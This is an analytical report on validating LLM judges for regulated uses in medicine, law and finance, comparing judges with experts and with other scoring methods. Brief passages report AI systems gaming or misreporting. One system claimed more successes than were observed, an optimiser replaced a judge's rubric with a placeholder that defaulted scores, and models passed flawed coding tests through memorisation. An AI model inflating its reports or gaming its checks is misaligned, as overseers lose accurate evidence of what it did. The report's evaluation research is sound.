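Suppose a manufacturer needs a score of 90%, and its device scores 93% in January. In June, the regulator asks for more tests on elderly patients. By then the vendor has replaced the judge, and the device scores 86% on the new tests. The device may be worse for elderly patients, or the new judge may be stricter. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a health benchmark, WellnessBench, on which replacing the judge moved pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models.

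Regulators have thought more about changes to the device than about changes to the judge. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks about detecting updates to a third-party model inside a device. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible solutions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering controls for device changes that range from keeping internal records to requiring authorisation before the change.

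Replacing a judge used only for testing doesn't change the device, so it probably wouldn't count as a device modification. But a predetermined change control plan commits the manufacturer to a particular way of assessing future updates. If the plan specifies a judge that the vendor has since withdrawn, the manufacturer can't follow the plan as written and may have to go back to the FDA.

The other rules help only a little. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement with companies that supply tools or services for a high-risk system. This might cover a hosted judge, since the Act's introductory text lists testing and evaluation among the purposes of such services. The US bank guidance recommends continued monitoring of vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret, but it does not cover generative AI. New York City's law requires a new audit every year rather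 than after each change of model.

A contract can require the vendor to keep one version available until the review ends, or at least to give notice of changes. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a standard test every night to catch unannounced updates to the device's model. If the device and the judge both run on hosted models, the manufacturer could not tell from a change in the score which model had changed.

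To separate the two, the manufacturer can have the judge rescore a stored set of the device's outputs, much as Zhang and Yang did with research proposals. If the manufacturer has also kept expert scores for those outputs, it can validate a replacement judge against them and then rescore the earlier results. Alternatively, it can run an open-weight model as the judge on its own computers. This prevents unwanted updates, but the judge may be less accurate than the best hosted model.

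### Does bias rule out LLM judges?

One argument for keeping LLM judges out of regulated domains is that they are biased and that bias is unacceptable there. Whether this argument holds depends on what "unacceptable" means and on how people use the judge.

None of the rules above requires error-free evidence. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the US bank guidance treats every model as a simplification with limits. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, both of whom make mistakes. Error becomes a problem when its size is unknown or when it is large enough to change the decision.

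For example, suppose a device needs a true score of at least 95% and a judge gives it 97%. If expert scores show that the judge's bias is between −1 and +1 points, the true score is at least 96% and the device passes. If the bias could be as high as +3 points, the true score could be as low as 94%, so the evidence doesn't show whether the device passes.

Calling bias unacceptable is much more reasonable when a judge's scores decide what happens to individuals. Knowing that a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound loan applications doesn't help the people it rejects, and a discriminatory effect doesn't become lawful because someone has measured it.

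LLM judges are generally biased, but the bias doesn't always affect the result. As earlier sections showed, evaluators can correct the bias on average with expert labels, rank models despite a constant bias, or use the judge only to choose which outputs people score.

The argument also holds only if a less biased alternative is available. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites an evaluation programme in which two human reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when scoring the same batches. If any bias disqualified a grader, many people would be disqualified too. There are still reasons to treat people differently. Several reviewers' errors may partly cancel out, and a human reviewer can take responsibility for a decision.

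The case for a complete ban is therefore mostly practical. A developer could try several judges and report only the one that gave the highest score, and a regulator might never find out. A ban would be easier to enforce than a standard for validation. But it would also stop companies from using judges to look for faults after release, when most outputs might otherwise go unread. The FDA is considering whether machine-based supervisory agents could do some of this monitoring. A ban is easiest to defend for significant decisions about individuals made without meaningful human review, which Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts.

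A narrower rule would forbid using a judge as the only evidence. This fits the FDA's idea of following benchmark tests with clinical confirmation, and the US bank guidance also recommends supplementing a model's output with other analysis. Separate evidence can catch mistakes that were too rare or too new to appear in the sample used to validate the judge. A company could comply by adding a token human review, so the other evidence has to be independent of the judge and capable of overturning its verdict. Reviewers who see the judge's score first may just agree with it. The rule would be excessive for routine checks during development that no one will use as evidence of safety.

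A ban on unvalidated judges follows most directly from the argument, because it targets errors of unknown size, and it is also closest to the existing rules. But its value depends on what counts as validation. In 2024, Innolitics suggested to the FDA that engineers and radiologists audit an LLM grader, with a target acceptance rate above 95%, and that a second leading model check the first. If "acceptance" means agreement with the experts, this target would still allow a bias of up to five percentage points in either direction, and the second model might miss the same errors as the first. Proper validation needs expert scores for the outputs of the model under test, with enough outputs for each group of people the decision affects.

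An evaluator who has those expert scores is no longer relying on the judge alone. For a release decision, banning unvalidated judges would therefore require much of the same work as banning judges as sole evidence. The argument from bias supports both bans, but not a ban on using judges in evaluation at all. For a decision about one person, even a well-validated judge is not enough, because its average error rates can't show whether a particular verdict is right. Someone with the authority to overturn the verdict has to examine the case.

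## How judges have performed in medicine, law and finance

In published comparisons with qualified professionals, some language-model judges matched practising lawyers, but one gave 85 points out of 100 to an exam answer that the examiners had given eight. Judges have generally done best at checking narrow criteria, such as whether an answer states a particular legal rule, and worst at weighing the overall quality of advice or reasoning.

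### Medicine

Two reviews cover the medical research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 134 studies, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) includes 49. Their search periods overlap, so some studies are probably in both.

The larger review summarises how well judges agreed with human experts on three measures.

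| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These figures come from fewer than 36 of the 134 studies, because some studies appear in more than one row. They may also overstate how well judges perform, since researchers whose judge did badly have less reason to publish.

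Agreement was high when the judge had something definite to check. In one study, a judge compared 13,290 statements about hospital stays with patients' records and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement on the quality of mental-health counselling was 73%. The lowest rate was 66%, when GPT-5.2 decided whether a medical term was an exact match for a database entry, broader than it, narrower than it or unrelated to it. But that task had four possible labels, so 66% is further above chance than it would be for a yes-or-no question.

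Li, Akhtar and colleagues also found lower agreement on more complex tasks. They report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The ranges mix different statistics, so the differences between them are only approximate.

The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues describe, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. In another, agreement was 80%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.59.

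A judge can also do well on ordinary cases and poorly on altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. Other judges were unreliable at spotting invented facts in clinical summaries. In a study of diagnosis codes, judges confused long-standing conditions with new ones, which made the model they were scoring look better than it was.

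The best evidence in favour of LLM judges in medicine comes from two large benchmarks. HealthBench, which OpenAI created with 262 physicians, uses macro-F1 to measure agreement. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report scores of 0.57 to 0.71 between the judge and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. MedHELM, which involved 49 clinicians from 14 specialties, used the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical scores and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The correlation was 0.47 between a panel of LLM judges and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

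### What the medical studies did not test

Of the 49 studies in the smaller review, 13 used no human experts to validate the judge. The other 36 used a median of three. Some of those experts wrote reference answers or looked over a sample of verdicts instead of scoring the same outputs as the judge, so probably fewer than 36 studies measured agreement with clinicians.

Tests for bias were even rarer, and 36 of the 49 studies reported none. Three studies tested for position bias, two for self-preference, one for length bias and one for demographic bias. None tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time, or whether the judge could distinguish a minor error from a life-threatening one. The last gap is especially serious because an agreement rate counts both kinds of error equally.

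Radiology was the most common single specialty, with six studies, followed by endocrinology with four. Li, Akhtar and colleagues identify emergency medicine, paediatrics and surgery as gaps, although three studies covered plastic or hand surgery. The larger review found a similar imbalance in the kinds of decision covered. Of its 54 studies on clinical decision support, 19 dealt with diagnosis and screening, eight with treatment, and five with safety and quality.

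GPT models were the only judges in 27 of the 49 studies. Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that when a GPT judge scores another GPT model, standard agreement measures can't distinguish accurate judging from "shared ignorance". That is true of agreement between models, but agreement with clinicians can reveal shared errors if the sample contains enough of them. The review doesn't measure how common these errors are.

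Its proposed remedy is MedJUDGE, a framework that asks for more evidence as the clinical risk rises.

| | Research and teaching | A person checks the result before clinical use | May directly influence care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts who validate the judge | From one site | Specialists from several sites | From several institutions, with replication |
| Tests for unfair or unstable scoring | Where feasible | All critical tests before deployment | All tests, with an outside audit |
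| Monitoring | Fixed version, with dates logged | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous |

Whatever the risk, a judge must first pass three tests. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes, and their correlation with answer length should be below 0.2. The framework also recommends using a judge from a different model family than the model under test.

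MedJUDGE addresses real gaps, but it is an untested proposal. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe the thresholds as starting points that still need checking on clinical tasks. A judge could pass all three initial tests and still be wrong, because the tests measure only whether irrelevant features affect its scores.

### Dietetics and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with professionals in an early and influential study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, such as how to manage a disease through diet or cope with anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their own field, and a GPT-4 judge did the same in both fields.

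GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field.

The researchers also asked which answer was better in particular respects. The table shows GPT-4's agreement with the experts when it was not told to act as an expert.

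| | Dietetics | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% |
| Educational value | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% |

Each figure seems to rest on only about ten questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The fall from 70% to 40% in agreement with psychologists about clarity, the most striking effect of the expert instruction, could also be due to chance.

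The written explanations show more about why the judge and the experts differed. Experts looked for harm, and one psychologist objected to a response that gave a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm or confuse a client.

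Laypeople agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on laypeople's preferences, but they did not test this explanation. They report the difference between laypeople and experts as highly significant, but all the overall rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that they are based on 25 questions per field. If so, the gap in each field is four or five questions, which could be due to chance in either field alone.

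Later results in mental health are mixed. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4o's scores for the safety of counselling responses had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores. In another, the correlation was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1's scores on the behavioural part of a rubric for psychosocial safety. Both studies concern safety in mental health, so the subject alone doesn't determine how well a judge does. The rubric, the model and the range of answers may all have contributed to the difference.

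### Law

The worst result for a language-model judge comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Its prospective members must write a judgment in a practice case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three AI systems in the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. The official committee marked the systems' judgments, and GPT-4o also marked them using criteria taken from the committee's documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

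| Model under test | Committee | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o's scores were 63 points too high on average. It gave all three models comfortable passes, ranked the wrong one first and scored the best and worst almost the same. Its marks for language were fairly close to the committee's, so nearly all of the gap came from legal substance. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave every one 28. The committee's objections included citations of articles that did not exist and of real ones that were irrelevant to the case.

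GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Similar help made it fairly reliable on the financial analysts' questions in *No Free Labels*. The reference may have helped so little here because the judge had to follow a long argument and award marks on eight criteria, whereas the financial answers were either right or wrong. The committee members said that the judgments looked convincing at first but proved unsound on closer reading.

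The study is much too small to show how often judges fail in this way, because it covers only three answers to one case, marked by one judge model that was already old in 2025. The committee also knew that AI had written the answers and might have marked them more harshly for that reason, though its members denied this. Harsh marking is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. The result shows that a judge can fail completely on legal reasoning even when it is given the right answer, but a current model might do much better.

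*Legal Research Bench*, a larger and more recent legal study, is far more favourable to LLM judges. It has 413 questions on US law, each with about nine yes-or-no criteria. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its sources are genuine. Before using a judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three LLMs mark 341 criteria, taken from 45 answers to 15 of the questions. The table compares the LLMs with the attorneys' majority verdict. The last two columns show errors as a share of all criteria.

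| | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Attorneys with each other | 83.4% | 0.644 | – | – |

The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its pass rate is only about one point too low, while Gemini's is about seven points too low. The two models have the same agreement rate.

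When an answer has to meet every criterion, one wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail it. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys considered met. If those errors were independent, a fully correct answer with nine criteria would pass only about 37% of the time. But GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of whole answers, with a kappa of 0.71, so the errors were probably concentrated in some of the answers.

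Studies from other legal systems also suggest that the choice of judge matters. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), ten LLM judges and two groups of Korean lawyers checked whether an answer covered each legal issue in a case and reached the right conclusion on it. The lawyers marked answers to 44 problems. The stronger judges, from the GPT and Gemini families, agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not.

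A judge that does well in general may know less about a particular country's law. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated how well a model had picked out the facts relevant to sentencing in 200 Chinese cases. Of the models tested as judges, the open model Qwen3-32B came closest to agreeing with the experts as much as they agreed with each other. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had seen fewer Chinese legal texts in training.

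Judges can also score some parts of a legal task better than others. In *AppellateGen* (2026), which covers appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The model judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the experts' scores on whether the verdict was right, but only 0.45 on whether the facts were right.

Agreement between language-model judges cannot replace comparison with human experts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrate-level tasks, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, but the agreement could equally come from shared preferences. Only a comparison with lawyers would show which explanation is right.

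### Finance

For finance, the most direct measurements described so far are in *No Free Labels*. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) present a position on how a bank should use a judge's scores, but they do not measure any judge against experts. They work at Prometeia, a firm with experience validating AI applications for financial institutions.

They argue that a judge should be "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth". Besides writing answers, a financial chatbot searches internal documents, calls other software and decides when to pass a case to a person, and it can go wrong at each step without the final answer showing it. Suppose a customer asks about the charge for repaying a loan early, and the chatbot looks it up in last year's price list. If the charge hasn't changed, the answer is correct and a judge will rightly pass it. But the same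 fault will produce a wrong answer once the charge changes, and only a check of which document the chatbot used would have caught it.

For this reason, Payzun and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence:

- fixed rules for tasks with a definite result
- separate checks of which documents the system retrieved and whether its answer follows from them
- records of the system's actions, such as the software it called and the values it passed on
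- expert review for open-ended or high-risk cases
- an LLM judge for qualities such as completeness, relevance and tone

They see the judge as most useful for diagnosing a chatbot's weaknesses. Separate scores can show that a chatbot is fluent and polite but careless with private data, which a single average would hide. They recommend keeping the judge's version fixed, calibrating it on human-rated examples, and sending cases to an expert when several judges disagree strongly.

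The price list example supports the paper's central point no matter how accurate the judge is, because a judge can't assess what it doesn't see. The paper's advice on running a judge is based on earlier research and the authors' own experience, and the paper gives no results showing how much that advice helps.

### How often experts agree with each other

If experts often disagree among themselves, it is unfair to expect a judge to agree with them on every output. The table shows the studies that measured both how often judges agreed with experts and how often experts agreed with each other. It includes *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), in which legal experts and LLM judges assessed how satisfied the parties to a simulated dispute would be.

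| | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietetics, 2024 | Agreement | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health, 2024 | Agreement | 60% | 72% |
| HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.57–0.71 | 0.57–0.73 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| *Legal Research Bench*, single criteria | Kappa | 0.71–0.73 | 0.64 |
| *Legal Research Bench*, whole answers | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.74 |
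| Satisfaction with mediation | Kappa | 0.23–0.36 | 0.34 |

These results weaken the general claim that judges fall short of professionals. GPT-4 did fall short in dietetics and mental health in 2024, but in the other studies the judges agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. The low figures for complex medical reasoning are therefore due as much to the task as to the judges. The Polish study isn't in the table because the committee gave one joint mark, so we can't measure how far its members differed.

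A judge could agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each dietitian picks the better answer 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two dietitians would then agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), as they did in the study, but a perfect judge would agree with any one of them 85% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge that agrees with individual dietitians 64% of the time is right about 70% of the time. It is therefore 15 points less accurate than they are, although the gap in agreement is only 11 points.

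The comparison in *Legal Research Bench* also favours the judges. It compares each judge with the majority of three attorneys, but compares the attorneys with each other in pairs. The majority is usually more accurate than a single attorney, so an accurate grader will agree with it more often. If the attorneys were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, a fourth, equally accurate attorney would agree with the majority on about 89% of criteria. The best judges agreed with it on 87.4%, so they were probably about as good as another attorney or slightly worse, although the table makes them look better.

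Matching the experts means little when they barely agree with each other. A kappa of 0.34 for satisfaction with mediation suggests that the question is too vague, or that legal experts can't tell how satisfied someone would be. A judge that agrees with the experts to the same degree hasn't shown that it can tell either. The sensible response is to rewrite the question or measure something else, such as what the parties themselves report.

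A fairer test of a judge would measure its error rate on the outputs where all the experts agree, counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately. The three attorneys' pairwise agreement of 83.4% implies that they were unanimous on about 75% of the criteria. Disagreement among experts can't explain a judge's errors on those criteria, so the error rate there would be a better measure of the judge than its overall agreement.

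## Other ways to score, and how to choose among them

An evaluator can also score outputs with fixed rules, software tests, proof checkers or experts, or measure what happens when people use the system. These methods also make mistakes, sometimes larger ones than a good LLM judge makes. Combining them with a judge can save money, but each combination adds its own bias.

### Exact answers and rules in code

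A verifier is a mechanical check of correctness. The simplest kind looks for the final answer in an output and compares it with an answer key. Others use rules to check part of an output, for example whether a chatbot quoted the current price. Writing the key and the rules takes time, but the checks take almost no compute to run and give the same result every time.

Rules tend to wrongly reject correct outputs that have an unexpected form. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that picks out risky passages in contracts. A rule compared each passage with the one a human reviewer had marked, dividing the number of different words they shared by the number of different words in the two combined. Scores below 0.50 failed. Suppose the reviewer marked 40 different words, including a lot of standard wording, and the model picked out only the 18 that mattered. The score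 would be 18/40, or 0.45, so the rule would fail a correct answer.

The program that runs a check can also go wrong. In one of Wahi's prototypes, an LLM repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the program filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The default was closer to the reference ratings on average, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken instructions. A program should report missing ratings as missing instead of filling in plausible numbers.

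### Executable tests

An executable test runs a model's code and checks what the code does. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. Some tests check that the model's change solves the problem, and others check that everything else still works.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers had already screened for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

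In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. The best models were then failing about 19% of the problems, so flawed problems could account for many of those failures.

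OpenAI also found that, for some problems, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem's description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model that has memorized the original solution can guess a name that the tests require, so it can pass a flawed test through memory rather than skill.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but its own later audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. According to VentureBeat, an audit by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, found that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. In the notation used earlier, p is 0.76 and q is 0.915, so a model that solved 60% of the tasks would score 49%, which is a larger bias than many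 LLM judges have.

Code can also pass good tests and still be unsuitable, so a team that wants to know whether code is ready to use needs more than a test score. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not accept about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the coding agents' ability, because the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human developers would.

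Adding tests can catch more faults. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates faulty changes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that extra tests can also reject valid alternatives. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct changes were written differently from the original developer's. They recommend reporting both how many valid solutions a set of tests accepts and how many faults it catches, and reserving some tests for the final score so the system can't use them while it works.

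### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and previously proved results. It doesn't need to be able to find the proof, so it can check the work of a model that is better at mathematics than any available judge or expert.

Checking a formal proof usually takes little computation. Most of the work is in translating the theorem and its proof into the formal language, especially in areas of mathematics where few of the definitions exist in that language yet.

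Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the person who set the problem intended. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. A careless translation can therefore make a hard theorem trivial or a true one false. Lean also lets a writer add new axioms, or mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which produces only a warning. An evaluator should have a mathematician read the statement, which is normally much quicker than checking a long proof, and should check automatically which axioms the proof relies on.

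### Expert grading

Some outputs, such as business advice or a counselling reply, can't be checked mechanically. Experts can score them, but they may apply different standards. A grading protocol therefore specifies beforehand who grades, what criteria they use, whether they know which model wrote an output, and how they settle disagreements.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, show how much time expert grading can take. They had 47 professionals write 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two experts independently graded the answers of six leading models without knowing which model had written which. The experts rated each answer from one to five on five qualities, marked the checklist and ranked the answers. Each expert spent about five hours per question, or 50 minutes per answer, and the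 grading took more than 4,000 hours.

The experts often disagreed. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.29 for the ratings and 0.52 for the checklist, so specific criteria made the grading more repeatable. Averaging over many questions still gave a clear ranking, and about 100 to 150 questions would have been enough.

Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade all the answers. It ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, but it exaggerated the differences. The experts' average ratings ranged from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, while the judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. The judge's ranking of the answers also matched individual experts' rankings more closely than those rankings matched each other. The researchers dismiss this as an artefact of the exaggerated scores, but stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers.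 More likely, the judge was more consistent than any one expert. The judge would have been good enough to rank these models, but not to report their absolute scores.

LLM judges can still influence the results when experts do the grading. The professionals had to rewrite each question until an LLM judge scored a smaller model's answers as meeting no more than 60% of the checklist. The strongest model's 56.9% success rate therefore applies to questions chosen partly for their difficulty, not to business questions in general.

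Expert scores are also hard to reproduce. Another group of experts would give somewhat different scores, and the original experts may not be available when a new model comes out. Having new experts regrade some of the old answers would show how much their standard differs from the original one.

### How many expert labels an evaluation needs

Expert grading is much more affordable when the outputs are short and the evaluator only needs an average score. If b is the model's true score and d is the acceptable margin of error, the number of labels for a 95% confidence interval is about

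n = 1.96² × b(1 − b) / d²

For a true score near 90% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 labels.

| Margin of error | Labels for a true score near 90% | Labels for a true score near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±5 points | 139 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 1,068 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 2,401 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 9,604 |

At five minutes per output, 385 labels take one expert about 32 hours. At 50 minutes per answer, as in *EuroExec*, they would take about 320 hours. Having two experts grade every output doubles the time, and measuring each group of users to the same precision requires a separate sample for each.

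Ruling out rare failures takes far more labels. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 3,000. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 outputs with no failures, or about 4,700 if experts find one failure. At five minutes per output, experts would need 250 hours to label 3,000.

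These figures allow only for chance in which outputs the experts happen to score, not for mistakes that all the experts share.

### Outcomes measured in use

A team can also check what an AI system achieved instead of how good its output looks. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used AI to convert database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They compared 216 converted pieces with a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. The other 108 weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers also found that a system's own reports of success could exceed what they observed.

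The same project shows that a judge isn't always the cheap option. In one part of the work, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversion itself. An LLM judge also changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero.

Once a system is in use, a team might count how often doctors correct its summaries or customers reopen complaints. These counts can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But they are available only after people have used the system, which may be too late if a mistake can injure someone. They also miss problems that people don't report. If 2% of answers are wrong and one in ten affected customers complains, the complaint rate is only 0.2%. Complaints may also rise or fall for other reasons, such as a busy season.

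### Judges that sort, abstain or vote

Many teams have a judge flag suspicious outputs for experts to review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and the judge flags 45 of them along with 60 sound outputs. Experts then need to read only 105 outputs, but they never see the five failures that the judge passed, and a report based on their findings would put the failure rate at 4.5% instead of 5%. The missed failures are also likely to be of kinds the judge recognises poorly. To estimate how many failures the judge misses, experts need to review a random sample of the outputs it passed, without seeing its verdicts.

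Wahi divides the work differently in systems that automatically improve their own instructions. Both mechanical checks and an LLM judge review each proposed change. The judge can reject a change that passed the checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. This stops it from allowing a change that breaks a clear requirement, but it also makes mistakes in the checks matter more. In Wahi's project, a data-loading error had reversed some human reviewers' decisions, and the system deleted correct compliance rules to match the wrong labels.

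Another option is to let the judge abstain when it is unsure and have experts score those outputs. Leaving them unscored would distort the result, because a judge usually abstains on difficult cases. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the 800 outputs that a judge scores and on 60% of the 200 where it abstains. The model's true score is 88%, but counting only the outputs the judge scored would give 95%.

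Abstention also depends on detecting when the judge is likely to be wrong. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested a leading LLM on simulated dice with known right answers and found that its stated confidence did not predict its actual error. The paper proposes using existing expert labels to learn how far to trust the judge on each item. It also separates items on which experts disagree from items on which the judge can't reliably predict what experts would say. Collecting more expert labels can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

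A panel of judges can decide by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and its wrong verdicts look more certain because they are unanimous. The nine judges described in earlier sections made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

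Some panels of judges help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which several small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. The benefit is less likely when all the votes come from one model. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines one such method, SE-Jury, which combines several judging strategies run on the same model. Using different instructions may correct some mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

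### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Evaluators often justify a judge by showing that it agrees with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. *PRBench*, the finance and law benchmark, did this on 101 tasks. The average kappa was 0.589 between two experts, 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, 0.603 for o4-mini, and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts almost as much.

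Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They recommend having at least three people, called annotators, label 50 to 100 outputs. The test then works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each output, compare how well that annotator's label and the LLM's label match the remaining annotators' labels.
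3. Calculate how often the LLM does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon).
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

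Suppose the annotator does at least as well as the LLM on 85% of outputs, and ε is 0.20. The LLM wins if the share of outputs on which it does at least as well as the annotator is significantly above 65%.

The allowance, ε, accounts for an LLM being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts, because experts cost more. In medicine or law, this makes the test most lenient where mistakes may do the most harm, so evaluators in those fields should choose ε according to the harm an error could cause.

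The researchers tested six LLMs from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed on nine of them, sometimes only with a better prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, whose "over 80% agreement" had helped make LLM judges popular. The MT-Bench sample was small, so the failure is only weak evidence against using LLM judges on that dataset. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, so a judge may be fit to replace a person on only some criteria.

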